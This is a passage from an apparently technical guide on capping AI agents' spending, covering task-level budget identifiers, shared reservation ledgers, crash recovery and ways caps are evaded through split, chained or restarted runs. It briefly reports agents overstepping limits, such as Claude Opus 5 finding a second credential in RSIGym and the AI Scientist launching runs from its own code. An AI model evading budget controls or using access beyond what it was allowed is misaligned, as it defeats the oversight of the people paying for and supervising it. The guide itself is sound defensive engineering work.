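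This can easily happen by accident. LiteLLM's session identifier is also a trace identifier, which engineers use to follow one request through several programs when something goes wrong. Creating a new identifier for every attempt is useful for keeping the logs separate, but it also gives every retry a new budget. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and write one fixed identifier into the code. All the agent's jobs then draw on the same $5, so an expensive job can block an unrelated one an hour later.

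If an agent's configuration refers to a named budget that nobody has defined, Docker Agent treats it as an error and does not let the agent run without a cap. LiteLLM's gateway, by contrast, starts a new count when it receives a session identifier it has never seen.

### Identifiers that the launcher issues

The launcher, the part of the orchestrator that starts runs, can issue the identifier instead. When the developer starts work on the ticket, the launcher creates a task identifier, records a budget for it, and gives the run a credential tied to it. The gateway counts every request made with that credential against the task's budget, whatever label the request carries. If the run asks for a helper, the launcher looks up the parent's identifier in its own records and gives the helper the same one. It does the same when it retries a crashed run or resumes a stored session. The agent can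 still request any number of helpers, but it can't choose which budget their requests count against.

Every descendant has to inherit the first run's identifier so that all the runs share one budget. Sharing a budget only among runs with the same parent is not enough. In the earlier tree of 13 runs, where each parent has three helpers, there would be one $5 budget for the original run, one for its helpers and three for the helpers' helpers. That adds up to $25, which is better than $65 but still five times the intended limit. The launcher should still record each run's parent. This record, called the lineage, makes it possible to see which branch spent the money.

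A launcher can't label runs that it doesn't start, such as those the AI Scientist launched from its own code. But if the agent can reach only the credential tied to its task, these runs still draw on the task's budget. This protection fails if the agent can find a second credential, as Claude Opus 5 did in RSIGym.

Inheritance also requires a parent run, and Wednesday's fresh start has none because a person launched it two days after the first run. The launcher can connect the two runs only if it prompts the developer for a ticket.

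### Lineage tracking in AWS Lambda

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already tracks lineage in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code in response to events such as a new message in a queue. If the code puts another message in the same queue, it triggers itself again and can continue indefinitely at the customer's expense.

AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda stops recursive loops. Each event carries a hidden label recording how many times it has invoked the customer's code. AWS's software updates the label when the code passes the event on. After about 16 invocations in one chain, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer. In an example on the AWS blog, the label contains a short identifier for the customer's program followed by the number 5, meaning five invocations.

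Lambda checks the count at launch, so if a queue resubmits the blocked message, Lambda rejects it each time and the customer's code doesn't run. An orchestrator could protect the billing company in the same way by refusing to launch runs for a task that has used up its budget. The 64 attempts in the earlier example of layered retries would then become a few paid runs and many refusals.

If each invocation were a $5 agent run, a limit of 16 would allow $80 of spending. The limit could also stop legitimate work. For example, a program that reads a long customer list one page at a time, queuing the next page as it finishes each one, could stop after about 16 pages. AWS lets customers turn the protection off for code that loops on purpose, but that code then has no limit.

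The count limits the length of a chain, which is different from the number of runs in a tree. Because the count travels with each event, code that produces two new events each time would presumably give each of them its own copy. Sixteen generations would then contain

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535

invocations, none with a count above 16. At $5 each, they would cost $327,675. A count that travels with the runs can therefore limit depth, while a limit on the total needs a record that all the branches share.

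Lambda also can't follow a chain through a service that doesn't carry the label. It can follow events through AWS's message queues and file storage, but not through DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, so a loop that includes DynamoDB can continue undetected. Detection also requires the customer's code to use a recent enough version of AWS's software. AWS therefore recommends billing alarms as well.

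### Work that passes through files

An agent's project folder can break the lineage between runs, as DynamoDB does. If Tuesday's run continues from notes saved on Monday, the notes carry no label and the launcher has no record of the connection. The orchestrator could record which task produced each file, then count any run that opens a task's unfinished work against that task's budget. This would link the runs even if a different person, session or model continued the work.

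This key can't catch a restart from scratch, because the new run reuses no output. It also misses a split whose parts never read one another's results. For example, if one run converts invoices and another refunds, both may start from the same original code and leave no link between them.

Its more serious problem is that it groups too many runs together. In a shared code repository, almost every run reads something that an earlier run wrote. If every such link puts two runs on one budget, the website run joins the payments run because it reads the new payments code, next month's report joins them because it reads the website code, and eventually everything the agents do shares one exhausted budget. Grouping all of the nearly 2,000 sessions for Carlini's compiler would have been correct, since they served a single project, but grouping all of the billing company's runs would be absurd because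 they do separate jobs.

One workable rule is to link runs until a person reviews the work and merges it into the company's main code. Someone could still break the link every evening by merging half-converted files, so the company would also need to link runs that share a ticket.

### People, credentials and organisations

A per-person budget limits work that one developer spreads over many sessions and tickets, but it doesn't limit the total for a task that passes between colleagues. It also covers all of one person's work, so a migration that uses up the budget can leave a developer unable to fix an urgent bug. In practice, the software usually identifies the person by a credential, which creates further gaps.

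In LiteLLM, a key can have an owner and also belong to a team. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* states that the owner's personal budget doesn't apply to a team key, but the team's budget and any limit on that member do. One version enforced the personal budget too, but the next removed this. The exemption is reasonable, because team projects shouldn't use up a developer's personal allowance. But a developer who has used $45 of a $50 personal budget can switch to a team key and keep spending, and if the company has set no limit for that member, only the team's budget applies.

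Ellipsis, a service that runs agents for software developers, applies its limits to each person and each API key separately. Ellipsis' *Account settings* implies that a developer with a login and two keys could have three allowances, or $150 in total if each were $50. An agent with only an API key can't raise its own limit, though, because only a signed-in owner or administrator can change the spending settings.

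Automated jobs often have the opposite problem, because a company may run all of them with one credential. A limit on that credential covers the billing migration, the nightly backup and the sales report together. If the migration uses it up, the other two stop as well.

An organisation-wide budget covers every run on the company's account, whoever launched it. It doesn't cover runs that an employee pays for with a personal card or through another provider. Like the earlier $2,000 team cap, it can allow hundreds of runs on one task.

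A company should check that the software enforces a budget set at this level. In April 2026, Everruns, a platform for running agents, let customers create budgets for users and organisations, but only its session and agent budgets could stop a run yet. An administrator could test for this by setting a $1 budget for a test organisation and launching a job that would cost $2.

### Calendar and rolling windows

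Limits on people and organisations usually cover a period of time. Suppose the billing company allows each developer $50 a day. With a calendar window, the total spent resets at midnight, so a developer can launch ten $5 runs between 11 p.m. and midnight and ten more by 1 a.m., spending $100 in two hours.

A rolling window counts whatever the developer spent in the last 24 hours. At midnight the ten earlier runs still count, so no money is available. Money becomes available again from 11 p.m. the next day, as each charge reaches 24 hours old. Apart from overshoot, the developer cannot spend more than $50 in any 24 hours.

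The difference matters less over longer periods. A 30-day stretch that begins in the evening touches 31 calendar dates, so the calendar limit allows one extra budget:

| Period | Most that a calendar limit allows | Most that a rolling limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours around midnight | $100 | $50 |
| 24 hours | $100 | $50 |
| 30 days | $1,550 | $1,500 |
| 365 days | $18,300 | $18,250 |

Neither rule limits the total cost of a long task. If the migration costs $50 a day and makes no progress, the company will have spent about $1,500 after a month under either rule. To limit the total, the company needs a count of spending that doesn't reset until the task is closed.

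With calendar windows, developers know when their budget will reset and can easily compare the totals with a monthly invoice. But the reset may fall during working hours. If the software uses Coordinated Universal Time, a company in California gets its new budget at 4 or 5 in the afternoon, so a busy team could use the old and new budgets within one working day.

Ellipsis combines three account limits, covering the last day, the last 7 days and the last 28. With limits of, say, $50, $150 and $400, the company could spend at most $400 in 28 days, compared with $1,400 under the daily limit alone. Over a year it could still spend about $5,200.

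The spending counter for a LiteLLM session budget expires after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the first charge, an agent with a $5 budget that runs continuously under one identifier can spend $5 an hour, or $120 a day. If each new charge restarts the hour, the agent gets a new $5 whenever it pauses for more than an hour. Administrators can change the expiry time and should make it longer than the longest task they expect.

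### Two legal rules against splitting

US law has two well-developed rules against splitting. Federal agencies can make small purchases with less paperwork, and the Federal Register (2025) records that the threshold for the smallest category rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) forbids officials to split a larger requirement into purchases below a threshold "merely to" use the simpler procedures or avoid the stricter rules for larger purchases.

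It treats the requirement, meaning what the agency needs, as one transaction. If an office needs $40,000 of laptops, four $10,000 orders still serve one requirement. The word "merely" leaves room for separate orders with a genuine reason, so intent matters. The model text in *FAR Overhaul* keeps a similar ban, although the formal rewrite was still a proposal in September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026).

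The second rule covers cash transactions, which banks must report when they exceed $10,000. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches count together. The customer's intent doesn't matter here, so two innocent deposits of $6,000 on the same Monday require a report.

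This is a calendar window, so deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday would fall in different windows. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers that gap by making it a crime to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report. The offence requires that intent and carries a prison sentence of up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

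A company can divide the work between software and people in the same way. The software groups runs by fixed rules, regardless of why anyone launched them. A manager considers intent only when deciding how to respond to a split that the rules missed.

### Finding splits afterwards

Some splits will get past any key, but they may still show up in the records as a cluster of runs that end just below the cap. Suppose the company has 200 finished runs whose costs would normally spread evenly between $0 and the $5 cap. About 8 of them should fall between $4.80 and $5. If 30 do, something is probably keeping their costs just under the cap.

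Runs that end at the cap or slightly above it don't count as evidence, since the cap is meant to stop them there. Clusters of runs below it can also have innocent causes. A wrap-up notice like Gleap's makes agents finish early, and software that refuses any call likely to exceed the cap stops runs just under it. A developer may also have chosen jobs that fit the budget, or the agent may produce the same report every week at a cost of $4.90.

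The company can learn more by raising the cap to $6 for a while. If the cluster stays near $4.90, that is probably what the job costs. If it moves to just under $6, the cap is affecting when runs end, though a wrap-up notice could cause that shift just as deliberate splitting would.

The next step is to compare the files that the runs used. A search for runs that edited the same files will find restarts but can miss the other patterns:

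| Pattern | Files that the runs edited | Better evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Different files in one project | Nearly identical instructions, launched close together |
| Chaining | Often different files | The later run reads notes or unfinished work from the earlier one |
| Restarting | Mostly the same files | The same instructions and the same starting version of the code |

In the migration, for example, the first run converts files 1 to 40 and the next begins at file 41. The notes may be the only file that both runs edited.

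If split tasks are rare, even a good test for them will mostly flag other work. Imagine 1,000 groups of similar runs, 20 of which are split tasks. A test that catches 90 per cent of the split tasks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other groups would flag 18 split tasks and 49 other groups, so only 27 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A warning is therefore a reason to look at the runs and perhaps put them on one budget, but it is weak grounds for accusing a developer of evasion.

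Detection also can't recover money already spent. AWS says its warning about a loop can take up to 3.5 hours to reach the customer, which is tolerable because Lambda has already blocked the loop. If a system only sent warnings, an agent that started a new $5 run every ten minutes could spend $105 before the warning arrived.

### A layered rule for the $5 agent

Since each key misses something, the billing company can use several and let a run continue only while all of them have money left. Ellipsis applies its limits this way, and Everruns lets the strictest budget decide among those that it enforces. The following amounts would suit the $12 version of the migration:

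- Each run may spend $5.
- Each task may spend $20 over its whole life. The launcher issues the identifier, and helpers, retries, resumed sessions and runs that open the task's unfinished work all inherit it.
- Each developer may spend $50 in any 24 hours, across all of that person's keys.
- The company may spend $1,000 in any 28 days.

If each run spends $1 catching up, three runs can finish the $12 of work for about $15. The $20 budget leaves room for one failed run. If the task has already spent T, the developer P in the last 24 hours and the company C in the last 28 days, the next run gets

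min(5, 20 − T, 50 − P, 1,000 − C).

Suppose the task has spent $17, the developer $46 and the company $400. The four amounts are $5, $3, $4 and $600, so the run gets the smallest, $3.

The task budget has the greatest effect on the earlier examples, shown here before overshoot and on the assumption that simultaneous runs can't spend the same money twice:

| What happens | $5 run cap only | With the layered rule |
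|---|---|---|
| Two levels of helpers, 13 runs | $65 | $20 |
| Three layers of retries, 64 runs | $320 | $20 |
| A nightly job that fails for a year | $1,825 | $20 |

The last row requires the scheduler to reuse one ticket until the job is finished. Each weekly compliance scan, by contrast, is a complete piece of work, so the company can reasonably open a new ticket for each one.

The company also needs a rule for runs without a ticket. Refusing them all would annoy people who want a quick answer, but allowing them without limit would let anyone avoid the task budget by leaving the ticket out. A $5 daily allowance shared by all of a developer's unticketed runs would cover small questions. If the launcher had failed to recognise the notes, this allowance would have paid for the colleague's run on Tuesday, but not for a second one that day.

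A developer who opens another ticket for the same migration still gets another $20. The personal limit caps this at $50, or two and a half tickets, in 24 hours. A weekly search for tickets that share instructions or files should then find the extra tickets.

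## Keeping one ledger across runs

The billing company's $20 task budget holds only if two runs can't spend the same dollar. Software outside the runs therefore needs to keep a ledger, a record of spending that remains after the runs end. The company also needs a rule for when to record spending, because an agent can launch several helpers within a second, and all of them can commit money before the first cost is known.

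### Reserving money before an action

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Read the remaining balance and work out the most that the next action could cost.
2. Reserve that amount, checking the balance and recording the reservation in one indivisible step.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Settle it by replacing the reservation with the actual cost.
5. Return the rest of the reservation to the balance.

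Suppose the coding agent is about to send 100,000 tokens of input at $3 per million, and the model may write up to 20,000 tokens at $15 per million. The input costs 30 cents and the output at most another 30, so the software reserves 60 cents. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the request costs 33 cents and the software returns the other 27 to the balance.

Let B be the cumulative budget, S the settled spending and R the sum of all open reservations. The software grants a new reservation e only if

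S + R + e ≤ B.

Settling an action that cost c adds c to S and subtracts its reservation e from R, so S + R changes by c − e. That change is zero or less as long as the action cost no more than its reservation. Neither step can therefore push S + R above B. Real spending can't exceed S + R, because each action in progress costs at most its reservation. A shared ledger lowers the worst case for N runs from N(B + o), where o is the overshoot of each run, to B.

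This result depends on several assumptions, most of which *Token Budgets* sets out. The estimate has to be at least as high as the real cost, so the model's output has to stay within its limit. The provider has to report usage truthfully, and its prices mustn't rise partway through the task. Every paid action also has to go through the ledger. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a central gateway handles all model and tool requests, and its design keeps the providers' credentials on the platform, so the agent has no other way to reach a model.

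A small error in the check can let spending exceed the limit. *budget* (2026), a spending-limit package for software called ionagent, reserves an estimate before each action. According to its documentation, spending can't exceed the limit if the estimate is high enough. But version 0.1.2, as documented, only checks whether settled and reserved spending have already reached the limit, without adding the new estimate. If $19.90 of the $20 is committed, a 60-cent reservation passes the check and the total can reach $20.50. The excess can't be larger than one reservation, so this is still far better than reserving nothing.

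The billing company has four limits, one each for the run, the task, the developer and the company. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a procedure for checking them together. In one indivisible step, the software checks every ledger that applies, refuses the action if any of them would go over, and otherwise reserves the amount in all of them. If the task has $3 left but the developer has only 40 cents, a 60-cent request fails and none of the four ledgers changes.

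### Three children and a cap of 60

Many programs check the balance before an action and record the cost afterwards, so several agents can read the same balance before any has recorded a cost. If the task has $1 left and ten agents all check the balance before any of them makes its 60-cent request, all ten requests pass the check and the agents spend $6.

*Token Budgets* includes an experiment on this failure. Khan had a program start three child agents at once under a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each child made one request to Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost 23 units. Khan tried several ways of protecting the cap, with 30 trials of each:

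| Method | Cap | Children that ran | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap divided equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap divided equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one child at a time use the ledger. If the program had held the lock for the whole request, the children would have had to take turns making requests. With a reservation, it needs the lock only while it checks the balance and sets the money aside.

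The locked version was safe but did only a third of the work. It reserved 31 units for each child, and two reservations would have needed 62, so it rejected two children. If it had queued them instead, one could have run, because the first child's request used 23 units and left 37, enough for another reservation of 31. The last child would still not have fitted. Software that queues refused requests can therefore do more work within the same budget.

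The result of thirty out of thirty shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in real software. Khan wrote the faulty program to demonstrate the problem and set the model's randomness to zero, so the trials were close to repetitions of a single observation. Khan also varied the cap and found that the unprotected version went over only when the three requests together cost more than the cap. A developer who tests such a program with a generous budget will therefore see no problem until the budget gets tight.

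Khan's preferred protection uses the programming language Rust, in which a value can have only one owner at a time. A program that tries to hand the same budget to two children won't compile. A correctly locked counter gave the same result in the experiment, so the advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

### The cost of reserving too much

A worst-case estimate is usually well above the real cost, and other runs can't use the difference until the action ends. If the migration has $3 left and every request reserves 60 cents, five helpers can work at once. A sixth has to wait, even if the five spend only 33 cents each, or $1.65 in total.

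Khan measured the excess across 5,190 requests. The default method estimates tokens from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved 2.51 times the real cost in the median case and 6.20 times on average, so a minority of requests must have reserved far more than they needed. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.11. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand reduced the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each request. That delay hardly matters for a coding agent that works for an hour, but it could matter for a customer waiting for an answer.

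Khan found that, with Anthropic's models, the byte count could understate the token count by a factor of up to 1.88 when a request contained complicated tool descriptions. The margin from doubling the estimate covers that case, so a developer who cut it to save money could lose the guarantee.

Over-reserving also leaves the end of a budget unspent. Khan added the ledger to Rig, an existing framework for agents, and gave it 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18, with almost a cent left. The average request had cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved roughly 5.6 times that, or just over a cent, so the next reservation didn't fit in the remaining budget. With 60-cent reservations, the migration could leave up to 59 cents unspent. That is about 3 per cent of the $20 task budget, but nearly 12 per cent of a $5 run cap.

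Khan calculates that for a service handling 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each, the default method would reserve $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. The $3,000 is the total of reservations made at different times, and most of each one is returned as soon as its request ends, so the company never needs the whole amount at once.

### One pot or separate allowances

When an agent launches helpers, they can all draw directly on the task's ledger, or the agent can give each helper an allowance and deduct that amount from its own budget.

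Suppose three helpers have $15 between them. The invoice work needs $2, the refund work $8 and the tests $3. If they draw on a shared pot, all three finish for a total of $13. If each has a $5 allowance instead, the refunds helper runs out before it finishes, while the other two finish with $5 left over between them. But if the refunds helper gets stuck in a loop, its allowance limits the loss to $5. With a shared pot, it could spend everything the others haven't yet used.

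Sub-agents that share a budget also don't automatically get equal shares. When Khan ran four sub-agents on one 5-cent budget in Rig, total spending stayed at 4 cents, but the sub-agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 requests because the software served whichever asked first. This may be harmless if they share a queue of similar jobs, but it is worse if the one that completed two requests was testing the others' work.

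*Agent Contracts* combines the two arrangements. The parent can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each job, or by negotiation, in which agents ask for amounts and a coordinator caps the requests. It typically holds back a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent. As agents finish, their unused money returns to a pool, so the amount available is

B_available = B_reserve + Σ(b_j − c_j),

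where b_j is the allowance of a finished agent j and c_j is what it spent. In the example, the invoices and tests helpers would return $5, and the parent could use $3 of it to let the refunds helper finish.

When an agent overspends, b_j − c_j in the formula is negative, and the reserve has to cover the difference. In the research trial, one of the three agents went 16,000 tokens over its allowance. The three had 100,000 tokens between them, so the usual reserve would have been 10,000 to 15,000, too little to cover the overrun.

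The best-known figure in *Agent Contracts*, a 90 per cent reduction in tokens, is weak evidence that budgets themselves work. In the experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Without a contract, the pair could take up to six rounds and used 34,606 tokens on average. With a contract, they could take up to three rounds, had a 50,000-token budget and received regular notices of how much remained, and they used 3,461 on average. That is so far below 50,000 that the budget can rarely have stopped them. The lower round limit and the notices probably explain most of the reduction. The pair solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the contract and 60.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

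Allowances need a rule against negative amounts, which is easy to overlook. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that limits what an agent may do at each stage of a conversation. The library also tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars, and subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $5 that gave a child −$5 would end up with 5 − (−5), or $10.

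Requiring the children's budgets to sum to no more than the parent's doesn't prevent this. If the parent has $5, allowances of −$5 and $10 satisfy the rule, but the second child can spend $10 and the first can't spend a negative amount to offset it. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. Sikaroudi also requires a child to have a limit on everything its parent has a limit on, because otherwise the parent could escape its own budget by handing over the work. The experiments in *Concordat* test whether airline agents ask for confirmation before changing a booking, so they provide no evidence about how well its budgets work.

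*Bounded Autonomy* assigns budgets to pieces of work instead of to agents. Trusted software divides the task into subtasks before the work begins and gives each one a single token budget when its turn comes. The agent can retry or change its plan within a subtask, but it gets no extra tokens for doing so, and it can't add subtasks. For the migration, that would mean one budget each for invoices, refunds and tests, however many runs each took. The disadvantage is that the agent may discover halfway through that the tax calculations need converting too, and the fixed plan has no budget for them.

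### When a run crashes

The *budget* package stores spending in a durable record, so a run that resumes after a crash can read its earlier spending. But the record is tied to the run's identifier, and developers can have the software delete it automatically when the run ends. A new run with a new identifier starts with a full budget. A limit on a whole task requires a record that is tied to the task and kept until somebody closes it.

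The ledger shouldn't be part of the carried state either. If the company keeps it in the project folder and restores yesterday's copy of that folder, it also restores yesterday's balance. *Agent libOS* avoids this problem when someone copies a process from an old checkpoint. The copy's budget comes out of what its current parent has left, so the checkpoint can't restore budget that the parent has since spent.

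The harder problem is an action that was under way at the moment of the crash. The provider may have completed a request and charged for it although the response never reached the agent. *Agent libOS* records what it intends to do, and reserves the maximum usage, before it contacts the provider. After a crash, it can then distinguish three situations:

| What the records show | What probably happened | What happens to the reservation |
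|---|---|---|
| No recorded intention | The action never began | There is none |
| An intention, and proof that the request was never sent | The action never began | The software releases it |
| An intention, and the request may have been sent | Nobody knows | The software charges the maximum, unless it has a better measurement |

*Agent libOS* never treats a timeout or a missing response as proof that nothing happened, and it doesn't automatically repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. If the provider keeps receipts and the developer has connected them, the software can look up what happened.

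*Agent libOS* counts model calls, tokens and other computing resources, but not money. One logical model call in its records can include several attempts to send a request, and a provider might charge for more than one attempt. A ledger in dollars should therefore reserve money for each attempt separately.

Crashes can also cause the software to settle the same action twice, for example when it sends the final cost, crashes before receiving a confirmation, and sends it again. The *budget* package stops the total of open reservations from falling below zero, but the total can still be too low. If two helpers each have 60 cents reserved and the software releases the first reservation twice, the total falls from $1.20 to zero while the second helper is still working. The ledger needs a separate identifier for each reservation so that the software can close each one only once. Mohammadi includes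 this among the properties a ledger must guarantee.

A run that hangs leaves its reservation open indefinitely. Mohammadi's design lets old reservations expire when the budget is running low, which frees money the run may never use. But the hung request could still go through after the reservation expires. Before letting a reservation expire, the company can cancel the run's credential and charge the budget the maximum for any request that may already have been sent.

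### A crash in the billing migration

Suppose the coding agent has spent $4.10 of the $20 task budget when it reserves 60 cents for its next request. The machine loses power before the response arrives. The orchestrator then starts a new run on the same task:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Left of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first run has completed its earlier requests | $4.10 | $0 | $15.90 |
| It reserves 60 cents and sends a request | $4.10 | $0.60 | $15.30 |
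| The machine crashes before the response arrives | $4.10 | $0.60 | $15.30 |
| Recovery charges the maximum | $4.70 | $0 | $15.30 |
| The second run reserves 60 cents | $4.70 | $0.60 | $14.70 |
| Its request costs 33 cents | $5.03 | $0 | $14.97 |
| The provider's records show that the lost request cost 35 cents | $4.78 | $0 | $15.22 |

Spending counted against the second run's own $5 cap starts from zero, but the task's ledger continues from $4.70. The last row returns 25 cents because the recovery software had charged 60 cents for a request that cost 35. If the provider had no record of individual requests, the company would lose the use of those 25 cents.

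Recovery charges the full 60 cents after the crash, even though the agent received nothing for it, because releasing the reservation could let repeated crashes escape the limit. Suppose a fault in the project makes every new run crash during its first request. If the orchestrator released the reservation each time, the ledger would stay at $4.10 and the restarts could go on forever. A thousand restarts, at a real cost of 33 cents each, would add $330 to the bill. When recovery charges the maximum, each further crash uses up 60 cents. The remaining $15.30 covers 25 more crashes, after which the orchestrator rejects the next reservation because only 30 cents are left.

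### Accounting through 240 simulated crashes

Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, tested whether a ledger stays correct when a long process stops and restarts. They simulated a system that repeatedly trains a robot to fold shirts, evaluates it and adjusts its own training. A person sets the budget in simulated GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and the system can't change it. After every ledger entry, the software checks that settled work plus work in progress is within the budget.

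In 200 runs with budgets of 20, 40, 80 or 160 GPU-hours, no run exceeded its budget by more than about 10⁻¹⁴ of an hour, which is a rounding error. The budget also limited what the system achieved, since all 50 runs with 160 GPU-hours reached the target score and none of the runs with smaller budgets did.

Ma and Wu then changed the number of processors or the length of each training step partway through 40 runs. This is a good test because it changes how many GPU-hours the remaining work needs. When a run resumed, the software first set aside enough GPU-hours for the final evaluation, then recalculated how much training it could do with the rest. All 40 runs stayed within their 20 GPU-hours and completed the evaluation.

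The crash test stopped the system at 24 points in each of ten simulated histories and compared the outcome with an uninterrupted run. All 240 runs recovered the same results and the same total recorded computing time. But in 30 of them, the system had sent the same request twice to its planner, the component that decides what to try next. These crashes came after the planner had responded but before the software had saved the response.

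The most useful result for anyone building a spending ledger is that the repeated planner calls added nothing to the recorded total, because the ledger counted only training and evaluation. The simulation's planner was a fixed set of rules, which cost nothing and gave the same answer each time. If it had been a paid language model, the company would have paid twice while the recorded total stayed the same, and the second answer might have been different. Calls to a paid planner would need their own reservations.

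Ma and Wu also deliberately damaged the ledger. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so the software can detect a changed or missing entry. It rejected all 70 altered ledgers and repaired all ten in which only the last entry was incomplete. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint and escape detection, so an agent shouldn't have permission to write to its own ledger.

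### Local caps as a fleet grows

Mohammadi's simulation compares local limits with a shared budget at a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it buys. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. Then a warning about rising prices gives every agent a reason to buy at once.

The ledger in this simulation counts the loss that would remain if the company tried to reverse a purchase, not the amount spent. That loss averages a quarter of the price. As with the $5 agent, every action is within its own limit, but the total may exceed its limit.

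| Agents | Loss with local limits only | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the company's limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With local limits, the loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent adds about 4.8 per cent of the company's limit, or $12,000, so ten agents stay within the limit but a thousand would far exceed it. In 300 simulated runs with 50 agents, the local limits failed every time and the shared budget never failed.

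The local limits also let through all of a $1.5 million transfer when colluding agents split it into pieces below the cap. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because it counted the amount at risk rather than the number of orders.

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once actual losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information, but reached 2.2 times the limit when the information arrived 50 time steps late. This is the same weakness as checking first and recording afterwards, on a larger scale.

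The shared budget was safe partly because it was very cautious. It counted 52 per cent of each purchase's price as a loss, a level that only one purchase in twenty would exceed, while the average loss was 25 per cent. When the budget was used up, the real loss was therefore about 25/52, or 0.48, of the limit. This caution also blocked ordinary purchases. All of those before the warning went through, but only 14 per cent of those after it did. A larger budget allowed more of them, but the risk of exceeding the real limit began to rise when the budget reached about one and a half times its original size.

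These results also depend on the charges being right. In the simulation, Mohammadi knew how losses behaved and could set the charges accordingly. The real loss could still exceed the limit when the software misclassified purchases, or when the charges were set for unrelated losses but one event caused many of them. Model requests are easier to price because providers publish their rates.

Keeping such a ledger takes little computing time. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming an amount across three levels took 2.6 millionths of a second, while a model's response can take many seconds. But the test kept everything in memory on one machine, so that time doesn't include the slower step of saving each entry where a crash can't erase it.

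### Spending that the ledger cannot see

Docker Agent can't count dollars for a model it has no price for. Concordat has no prices, so the developer's program has to report what each request cost. In version 0.0.3, the software that ran the agents also ignored a dollar budget that had reached zero, so the dollar limit failed even when the developer reported every cost correctly. Concordat's token limit doesn't depend on these reports, because the library counts tokens itself and limits each response to the number remaining.

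The provider's own reports can be wrong as well. Khan cites four bug reports from one agent framework about missing or incorrect usage figures, and simulated what happens to a ledger that relies on such figures:

| Share of real usage that the provider reports | Sessions over the cap | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| One half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
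| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The figures imply that these sessions stopped with roughly half of the cap recorded as spent, because the next reservation would have taken the total over it. Stopping that early limited the overspending. The billing company's 60-cent reservations are small compared with its $20 cap, so if its provider reported only half of the real usage, the task could cost nearly $40.

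The ledger alone can't reveal this, because it is built from the same reports. Comparing it with the provider's bill helps if done soon enough. When the simulated provider reported one fifth of the usage, correcting the ledger after every three requests reduced the average excess from 138.0 per cent to 22.9 per cent. A monthly invoice would arrive long after the migration had finished. By then, the company could only correct its organisation-wide ledger and use a larger safety margin for the next task.

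Some providers also charge for reasoning that the model doesn't show in its answer. According to Khan, this hidden text is between 5 and 50 times as long as the visible answer. A reservation based only on the visible answer would be much too small, so the developer should set the provider's limit on reasoning and reserve enough to cover that limit in full. If a response breaks off before its final usage report, the safe course is to charge the maximum, as after a crash, and then correct it from the provider's records.

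When a task uses several providers, each provider can limit only the spending on its own service, so a $20 limit at each of three providers allows $60 for the task. The company needs one ledger that covers all of them. If its agents also run on several machines, they all need access to that ledger. Khan's version can't provide this because it exists inside a single program.

Khan outlines but has not built an extension in which each machine borrows part of the budget from a central service and later reports what it spent. If a machine borrows $5, spends 50 cents and then disappears, the central ledger has to count the whole $5 as spent until the actual amount is known. Four such losses would use up the $20 budget after only $2 of real spending. Loans of 60 cents would lose much less in a crash, but the agent would have to contact the central service before almost every request.

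## Rules for restarting after a budget runs out

A ledger can stop the billing migration at $20, but the company still wants the last 12 files converted. Without agreed rules, the most impatient person will decide what happens next. The company needs rules on who may continue a task, how often, and what happens to the count.

### Resuming, restarting and adding money

A button marked "continue" could do any of three things:

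| Action | What happens to the work | Money already spent | Task budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming | A new run continues from the saved files and notes | Still counts | Stays at $20 |
| Restarting | A new run begins again from the original code | Still counts | Stays at $20 |
| Authorising more money | Nothing changes until a run uses the money | Still counts | Rises by the approved amount |

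Resuming and restarting are decisions about the work, so neither should change the budget. Only the $5 run cap should reset, because it is meant to limit the damage from one bad run.

Let B₀ be the original budget, A₁, A₂ and so on the approved additions, and T the total spent. The task then has

B₀ + A₁ + A₂ + … − T

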